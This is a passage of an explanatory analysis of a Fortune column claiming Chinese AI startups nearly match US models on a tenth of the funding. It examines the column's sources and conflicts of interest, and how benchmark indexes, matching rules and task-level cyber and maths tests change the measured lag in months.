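# Do Chinese AI labs match US models with a tenth of the funding?

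## What the Fortune article says and where its numbers come from

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. The American companies have led, with far more money. Analysts now measure the Chinese companies' lag in months, even though US export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips. Whether Chinese companies can stay this close on smaller budgets matters a good deal to investors and both governments.

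The American business magazine Fortune published *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* on October 7, 2026. Yap (2026) argues that Chinese startups have almost caught up technically with their American rivals on barely a tenth of the venture funding, and that a shortage of money now threatens them more than any shortage of technology.

The piece is an opinion column from Fortune's commentary section, where a standard notice attributes all opinions to the author alone. China Money Network (2026), a service that tracks Chinese venture deals, reprinted the notice a day later with a summary of the piece. Yap takes the statistics from other people's work and links to sources for most of them.

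### The author's business

Alvin Yap is chief executive for Asia at EquitiesFirst, a finance company. He worked in corporate finance at Credit Suisse and then spent nine years at CICC, a Chinese investment bank, according to The Org's career profile, *Alvin Yap*. EquitiesFirst says it provides capital to listed companies, entrepreneurs and investors against publicly traded securities. This means that someone who owns shares in a listed company hands them over as security and receives cash.

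Hubbis' *EquitiesFirst’s Singapore MD on the Firm’s Rather Unique and Flexible Stock Financing*, an older interview with the firm's Singapore managing director, gives typical terms. The loan is usually 60 or 70% of the shares' value, at 3 to 4% interest, so a founder with $10 million in listed shares could borrow $6 or $7 million. During the loan, EquitiesFirst holds title to the shares and may trade them. When the borrower repays, the firm returns the full number of shares, and the borrower keeps any rise in their price.

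According to China Money Network, the remedies at the end of Yap's column include public listings and "leveraging equity assets", which presumably means borrowing against shares. Founders have publicly traded stock in their company to pledge only after it lists, so a founder who followed both pieces of advice would become the kind of customer EquitiesFirst serves. The author line in Fortune gives Yap's title and employer but not what the employer sells.

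He made a similar case earlier, in April 2026, when he wrote in Singapore's Business Times that family offices, the private firms that manage a rich family's wealth, could help fund the city's startups and small companies. A promotional write-up, VCPost's *EquitiesFirst Sees Singapore’s Family Offices as a Bridge Between Booming Wealth* (2026), explained the commercial side: family offices could borrow the cash from firms like EquitiesFirst, using their shares as collateral instead of selling them.

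None of this makes the statistics wrong. The column's two main figures come from a research group and a consultancy, and a reader can check them without trusting Yap. His claim that money is the main threat and his choice of remedies deserve more suspicion, because they are judgments that his commercial interest could influence.

### Who builds the models

The headline is about startups. According to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, China's model business has narrowed to five leading startups: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (now usually called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Four of them come up often in the debate.

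DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model. Its parent company claimed the model cost only $6 million to train, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). The parent is a hedge fund, and shortly before the first Chinese model startups went public, The Information reported that the fund was still paying all of DeepSeek's bills. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3, on which Yap bases much of his argument. Z.ai began at Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and earns its revenue mainly from enterprise customers, according to Caixin Global (2025). MiniMax, from Shanghai, targets consumers instead, according to Caixin Global (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

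Unlike startups, Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI with earnings from their other businesses. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud conglomerate that also makes the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok, develops its own models and is Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, according to Boston Consulting Group, or BCG (2026). Comparing a country's best models with its startups' funding leaves out this spending, because some of those models come from companies that venture investors do not fund.

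Venture capital is money that investment funds put into young private companies in return for shares. AI startups spend much of it on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. People measure compute in chips, money or arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, its January 2026 model.

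A startup can rent its compute from a company that owns data centers. The owner's spending on buildings and chips is capital expenditure, which means spending on long-lived assets. When a large technology company builds a data center with its own profits, it adds a great deal to its country's compute, but the spending isn't counted in the country's venture capital total.

Models can also be open-weight or closed. Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, its weights, until it performs well. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, while the maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a rough national split, with the leading American companies closed and many leading Chinese developers open. Exceptions include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which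 Epoch AI lists as available only through Alibaba's service, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

### The argument, step by step

Yap starts with the technology. Kimi K3, which he calls the world's largest open-weight model, has approached the performance of America's frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones in existence. The best Chinese models, he writes, now trail the top releases of OpenAI and Anthropic by four months, down from seven at the start of the year. Chinese models also handle more than half of all token traffic. (A token is the small chunk of text, often part of a word, in which models read and write and by which their makers bill.)

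The headline says Chinese startups can "match" American models, but the summary line under it puts them "just months behind", and the body puts them four months behind. The text therefore supports only the claim that they trail. Editors usually write headlines, so the inconsistency may not be Yap's. The July news report behind the word "approached", in Fortune (2026), also stops short of saying that Chinese models match American ones. It describes Kimi K3 as a surprise because of its timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among many who had not expected a Chinese lab to come so near the best American models for at least another six months. This is good evidence that Chinese progress beat expectations, but it doesn't measure the remaining gap.

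Yap then turns to the comparison of venture funding. Chinese founders used to rely on venture capital and on government guidance funds, state-backed funds that invest in sectors the government favors. Yap considers both inadequate, because the guidance funds prefer more established startups and early-stage venture capital is only now recovering from a three-year fundraising drought.

He gives three reasons why founders need other sources. The first is rising costs. CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, has raised its prices for months and refused relief even to Huawei, one of its largest customers. Engineers who specialize in large language models are among the highest-paid technical workers in China, and startups must outbid both the founders' former employers and American companies for them. These costs show that Chinese startups need more money than before, but they are weaker evidence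 that the startups are worse off than their American rivals, who also have to buy memory and hire engineers. Yap also gives evidence to the contrary. More than half of the studies at the top AI conference had lead authors based in China, which suggests a deep supply of talent close to home.

The next reason is that outside funding is scarce, for which there is much more direct evidence. Venture investors put $20 billion into Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026 and $267 billion into American ones. Chinese state banks have orders to favor technology, but bad loans elsewhere on their books may leave them with less to lend. The Information points out that US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI also limit the private capital available to startups like MiniMax and Zhipu.

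Finally, profits are a long way off. Yap writes that Chinese enterprise software firms sell mainly at home, while their American rivals have customers worldwide, better-known brands and bigger research budgets. Zhipu did lose heavily in the first half of 2025, about twelve yuan for every yuan of revenue, going by the figures in Caixin Global. The point about markets is weaker, because it concerns software firms in general and seems to conflict with the claim that Chinese models now account for over half of token traffic. Both could be true if the traffic brings in very little money. BCG put the price of Kimi K2.6, China's top model in May 2026, at $1.71 per million tokens, against $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

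Yap allows that startups building applications on existing models may not need vast sums, and that business customers can pay for some of the development. He sees no such exception for companies that train the models themselves, because closing the performance gap increasingly depends on having their own computing capacity. This fits a little awkwardly with the article's focus on money, since under export controls a Chinese company may have the money for advanced chips and still be unable to buy them.

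The column ends with remedies, which China Money Network summarizes. The first is Hong Kong, where global investors can fund Chinese companies and startups have begun to list early. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, funded much of their growth with private capital. Listing is already a proven route. By April, shares in MiniMax and Z.ai had risen more than 500% and 700% from their January offering prices, Fortune (2026) reported, although each company had less than $100 million in revenue and was losing hundreds of millions.

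The column next suggests private credit, which means loans from investment funds rather than banks. *Private Credit in Asia 2.0*, from the investment-fund trade body AIMA, projects that this market will grow from $59 billion in 2024 to $92 billion by 2027 across the Asia-Pacific region. Even the larger figure, which covers every industry in the region, is about a quarter of the venture capital that American AI startups have raised since 2023. The column also concedes that these lenders prefer large or established companies, so the startups that most need the money are the least likely to get it. The remaining suggestions are revenue sharing, in which an investor advances cash for a cut of future sales, and the use of equity that EquitiesFirst's own business depends on.

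### The sources behind the numbers

Besides Epoch AI and BCG, the article links mostly to news and commentary: CNBC for token traffic, Breakingviews for quarterly venture totals, and the finance site BigGo for a surge in job postings.

| Claim in the column | Linked source | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models four months behind, down from seven at the start of 2026 | Epoch AI | Average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026, whatever their country |
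| US AI companies raised over $380 billion in venture funding from 2023 to 2026; Chinese startups barely a tenth of that | BCG | AI-related venture capital raised by US-based startups since 2023, "around $380 billion" |
| Chinese models' share of token traffic up from 1.2% in 2024 to more than half | CNBC | Share of tokens, probably on a single marketplace |
| Venture investment of $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the US, first quarter of 2026 | Breakingviews | Venture investment as a whole, not only in AI |
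| 154 billion yuan ($22.8 billion) in newly registered Chinese venture funds, first five months of 2026 | None | Money under the funds' management, not money that startups have received |
| AI job postings up about twelvefold in a year | BigGo | Advertisements, not hires or salaries |

The token figure is the easiest to misread. It probably describes OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, since Fortune (2026) reported in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones there. Such a count would leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. BCG's similar-sounding projection, that China would process over half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026, is about use inside China. Neither number measures how good a model is, since a cheap model can win a lot of traffic while performing worse than the best ones.

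The quarterly venture totals put Chinese funding at about a thirteenth of American funding, a wider gap than the column's tenth, but they cover every industry. The comparison also depends heavily on the period chosen. If most of that $267 billion went to AI companies, a single quarter supplied a large part of everything American AI startups have raised since 2023.

BCG's text gives the American total but no Chinese total, so readers have to reconstruct the one-tenth figure. The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which compared open models with closed ones and averaged the gap over the months since January. That average doesn't give the gap in October, and it can't show that the gap has shrunk since the start of the year.

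## How to measure the gap in months

To measure the gap in months, an analyst has to convert benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions or tasks) into time. The answer depends on whether the analyst looks back or forward, which index of ability they use, and how they treat the weeks between model releases. For Kimi K3, defensible choices in July 2026 gave gaps from just over one month to about eleven.

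### Points or months

The simplest comparison doesn't measure the gap in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It reports a 2.7% American lead on Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

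A percentage of such a rating means very little, because only the differences between ratings predict votes. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction, but would shrink the percentage. If the leader has about 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points. By the chess formula, a model 40 points ahead should win about 56% of the votes. This small lead in popularity could correspond to a few weeks of progress or to a year, depending on how fast ratings were rising.

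Even on a better scale, points don't convert neatly into months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That step took OpenAI more than eight months. The two figures can both be right because the frontier moves in jumps, and different companies make them. When one company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag in months doesn't, because it is counted from the date when the leaders were at the follower's current level.

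### Looking back and looking forward

The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure how far behind a follower is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability.

The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose a Chinese lab is 8 points behind. On the ECI, scaling01 estimates that Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates the leader passed the follower's present level 8/25 of a year ago, or just under four months, but the follower needs 8/13.8 of a year, about seven months, to reach the leader's. (Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without one model, Mythos Preview, that it has not released generally.)

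People usually quote the backward-looking gap because they can look it up, whereas the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. The backward-looking gap is also smaller when the follower improves more slowly than the leader, so it makes the follower look closer. An investor who wants to know when a Chinese startup will match today's best American model needs the forward-looking gap.

Another problem is that two models almost never have exactly the same score. An analyst can match the follower to the next frontier model above it, which understates the lag, or to the last one below it, which overstates the lag. Fitting a trend line to each country's models avoids this choice, and scaling01 prefers this method, but a smooth line can hide a real change of pace.

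Finally, the gap depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, and then drops. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) puts the widest gap for open-weight models, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 only weeks later, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts that model 130 days behind. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, dates the smallest gap to within a few weeks of yaroslavvb's widest.

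### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI. When a benchmark saturates, the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer separates them. A test hard enough for this year's models would have been far too hard for those of 2023, so few tests are useful for both.

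Examiners have long had the same problem with pupils who sit different exams, and their solution is item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score higher, up to a limit of 100%, and the slope determines how steeply the score rises with capability.

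Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a model exactly at the difficulty level would score 50% on both, and a model 8 points above it, the size of the average gap in 2026, should score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI.

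Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand or use release dates, companies or compute in the calculation. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since a score near zero or 100% is little help in measuring how weak or strong the model is. Epoch AI publishes each ECI as the mean of a range of plausible values, with a 90% interval around it.

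The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so the leading models' scores rose very roughly a point and a half per month over that period.

People still have to choose which benchmarks go into the index, and one number can't describe every kind of ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes the same point by comparing models with humans. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both groups.

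A lag in months depends on the distances between models' scores, which are less stable than the models' ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Dropping the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73. If Epoch AI's scale behaves the same way, researchers could agree on which model is better and still disagree by months about the lag.

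Epoch AI has also changed its own method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the current version, which has better-founded error margins. Within weeks, Tim H (2026) objected to its handling of perfect scores in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% implies a capability about 11 points higher than 99% does. Other benchmarks dilute the effect, but the choice of cutoff can still shift the strongest models' scores. Scores from different versions of the index therefore don't belong in one calculation.

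### How the Artificial Analysis index works

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes the other index most cited in this debate. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average with a maximum of 100. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on October 27. This version has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The firm's staff choose the tests and the weights.

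This is scaling01's main complaint. In the July version, tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight, and a point on an easy test counted as much as a point on a hard one. The ceiling at 100 also distorts the comparison, because a leader near 100 has little left to gain, and a follower can appear to catch up only because the leader's score can't rise much further. Still, scaling01 thinks the index ranks models well and matches users' experience, and treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which may be the better thing to measure for a company choosing a model to buy.

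The choice of tests can change the measured gap within a week. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 when Moonshot opened access to it on October 23, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Version 5 of the tests came out four days later. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and ranked seventh at best. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

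I would put more trust in the later number.

Version 5 takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, so labs cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index on the day it released version 5. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index uses item response theory, as the ECI does, and is meant for comparing models released years apart. The Intelligence Index can't be used for that because its tests keep changing.

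### Did the gap fall from seven months to four?

Yap's seven months and his four both match averages from Epoch AI, but the averages measure different things.

The seven-month figure probably comes from Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models since 2023. Every frontier model in that period was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The newest models in the accompanying data date from December 2025, so a reader in January 2026 could easily have mistaken the three-year average for the current gap. The four-month figure instead measures how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026, so the two figures compare different groups of models over different periods.

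Comparing open-weight models with closed ones largely overlaps with comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed models are American. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, so leaving out China's closed models made little difference. Four months is a fair estimate of the Chinese lag in early 2026. But Chinese models had already come within four months of US models at least once before 2026, so a gap this small is not new.

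Comparing like with like gives a mixed answer. An earlier Epoch AI page put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, so that measure has gone up. (The same page equates its 7-point gap with the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. In the later data those two models are less than 3 points apart, a good example of why scores from different versions don't mix.)

For China alone, Epoch AI's spring scores allow a rough check that matches each model to the first American one at or above its level:

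- DeepSeek-V3.2, the best Chinese model of December 2025, scored 146.5. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level seven and a half months earlier.
- Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, which puts it nearly six months behind GPT-5.
- Kimi K2.6, from April, was five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

So Yap may be right that the gap narrowed in early 2026, even though his two numbers can't establish it. But the evidence is thin because it consists of three releases whose scores are about 5 points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in each score.

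### Kimi K2.6, worked through

Kimi K2.6 illustrates how much the matching rule matters, because its score falls between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | |

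Kimi K2.6 is five months behind if the gap is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to do at least as well, and more than eight months behind if it is measured from GPT-5, the American model it had overtaken. A straight line between the two American models reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of nearly seven months.

At least one other model, GPT-5 Pro, belongs in between. OpenAI released it on October 7, 2025, and Epoch AI gave it 150.3 in an older scoring run. If that score still holds, GPT-5 Pro is the most recently released model that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, and the upper figure drops from 8.4 months to 6.4.

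The intervals are wide enough to cover all of these differences. Kimi K2.6's score could be as low as 148.4, which would make it weaker than GPT-5, or as high as 159.3, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, released by OpenAI only the month before, and leave hardly any lag. But considering each interval separately overstates the uncertainty about the gap. Each interval extends much further above the score than below it, which suggests that the models share much of the error. If Kimi K2.6's score is too low, GPT-5's probably is too, and the gap between them would change less than either score.

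### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* states that the model's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people nevertheless took the release as the moment when China caught up. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 on the Intelligence Index of the time, comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and to GPT-5.5.

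Epoch AI had no ECI for the model yet, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one from the benchmark results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The same analysis gave very different lags on the two indexes.

| Backward-looking result for Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to neighboring American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
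| Distance between national trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Chinese models overtake American ones | Late 2027 | Never, on current trends |

The last row is the most striking, because someone could use the same article to argue that China will soon lead or that it never will. The indexes usually agree closely. Using other models' scores, scaling01 estimated from Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score that its ECI should be 158.3. The directly calculated ECI was almost 3 points lower, partly because of a weak result in advanced mathematics. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the Artificial Analysis index of the time overstated Kimi K3's ability. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which makes it an expected improvement rather than a sudden leap.

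To measure the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations on April 7. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI was 161, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own steeper line reaches that score in 8.6 months and Z.ai's in 8.8.

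The gap also depends on the date it is measured. The American model just above Kimi K3 on the preliminary ECI was GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5. That model was seven months old when Fortune published Yap's column on October 7. Unless a newer Chinese model had overtaken Kimi K3 by then, the backward-looking gap on this measure was seven months when the column reported that it had fallen to four.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

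Two weeks after the column, Moonshot narrowed the gap again with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best estimate of the remaining gap is Raschka's, from December 3, 2026. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. This matching rule gives the shorter lag.

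Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4 and 93 days, about three months, by December 3. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, and counting from that date would reduce the initial lag to 52 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, as does Epoch AI in its four-month figure, but here the open-weight leader is Chinese and the closed leader is American.

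His results also allow a loose check on the July forecast. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5, whose ECI of 160 was close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. If it also beat Fable 5 on the ECI, Moonshot would have reached that level about six and a half months after Mythos Preview, two months ahead of scaling01's central forecast. But it might well not, because Kimi K3 did noticeably worse on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index.

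By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that it had also set an ECI record of 174. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year. At that rate, going from Kimi K3's 155.5 to 174 would take 16 months, until about November 2027. This extrapolation is crude, because the ECI has changed since July and Kimi K3.1 Pro has presumably covered part of the distance. But it would put Moonshot about a year away from matching Fable 5.2, while the backward-looking gap is three months.

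## How the gap changes with the task and with unreleased models

An index gives one lag per model, but a model can lead at one kind of work and trail badly at another. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on the preliminary ECI, but it was ahead of every American model at one common programming job and behind a seven-month-old American model in advanced mathematics. A company that wants websites built or a government that worries about hacking would learn little from the average.

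### Where Chinese models lead or tie

Kimi K3's clearest win was in front-end coding, building the part of a website or app that users see. In Arena's blind tests, developers preferred its work to that of every leading American model, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone and cited Arena's rankings as its first evidence. But a vote for the better-looking page is weak evidence that the code behind it is secure or easy to maintain, and even weaker evidence of how well the model does other kinds of work.

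Kimi K3 also did well at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run at full speed. scaling01 puts it at the frontier alongside Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests this skill. Researchers test new model designs with experiments, and faster kernels let those experiments take less chip time, so the skill is especially useful to a lab that is short of chips.

In larger software projects, the closest Chinese model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August. KrASIA reported that it ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering, with an average rank of 4.50 to Fable 5's 2.88. GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for the test.

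*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined four tests of software engineering, research and office work, and Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5. The firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better products, but they also consider benchmarks an imperfect guide to real work.

### The joint government test of Kimi K3

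The best-documented weakness is in cybersecurity. A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results from two tests of the model's hacking ability.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes both tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets toward exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 attempted it ten times.

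| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome, of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores. Kimi K3 beat Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June, which scored 24.4% and reached step 11 on average. But Kimi K3 trailed the American models by far more than one would expect from the web-design votes.

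The institutes call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the results overstate what any of these models could do against a well-protected company.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to handle. The weaker model may therefore sometimes be more useful for repairing software.

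### The cyber gap in months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had already measured the gap in months for two earlier Chinese models by comparing them with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

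DeepSeek V4-Pro's results varied even more. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been at the cyber frontier. The lag therefore varies within a single subject, and the Chinese models seem to do worse when they must keep a long plan going. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had found lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed by early summer.

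Z.ai released GLM-5.3 soon afterwards. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's result, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The July result is therefore out of date as a measure of the state of Chinese AI.

GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, according to Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but that GLM-5.3 remained behind the leading models.

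Anthropic's researchers describe a smaller gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models similar in ability to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", just over four months after Anthropic announced it. They compare one skill, building a complete exploit without help, whereas Epoch AI's index combines several tests. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has argued for keeping such models restricted, so it has some interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous.

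### Mathematics and visual reasoning

According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. It therefore lagged by more than seven months on these problems, compared with about five on the index as a whole.

Open-weight models were also about seven months behind at understanding pictures of half-built furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes this test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The test is small, but scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If progress was steady, seven months would be worth about 36 percentage points, which might separate a useful assistant from a useless one. A user might hardly notice the same lag on tasks where progress is slow.

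### Why published scores can mislead

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 12 of the benchmarks test agents, 12 test vision, 8 test coding and 3 test knowledge and reasoning. Moonshot published no results on cybersecurity, very long texts or serious mathematics, and outsiders found Kimi K3 weak in two of those areas. The published results are good evidence that Kimi K3 codes about as well as the American models, but they can't show that it is better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

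GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Z.ai published its score on CyberGym, another security benchmark, where it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8%. That score alone would suggest that China had drawn level in cybersecurity, but two months later Lee and Barry put the lag at six to seven months.

Labs can also aim their training at public tests without having the answers. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a lab can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's and train the model on those. This raises the model's score more than its general ability.

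The main evidence that this affects the measured gap is the comparison of 17 benchmarks, in which open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The researchers collected about 110 gaps from nine public and eight private benchmarks. Using only Chinese open models made almost no difference for the period since mid-2024.

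A gap nearly twice as large on private tests is what one would expect if open-model developers trained for the public ones, or failed to remove test questions from their training data. But there are other possible explanations:

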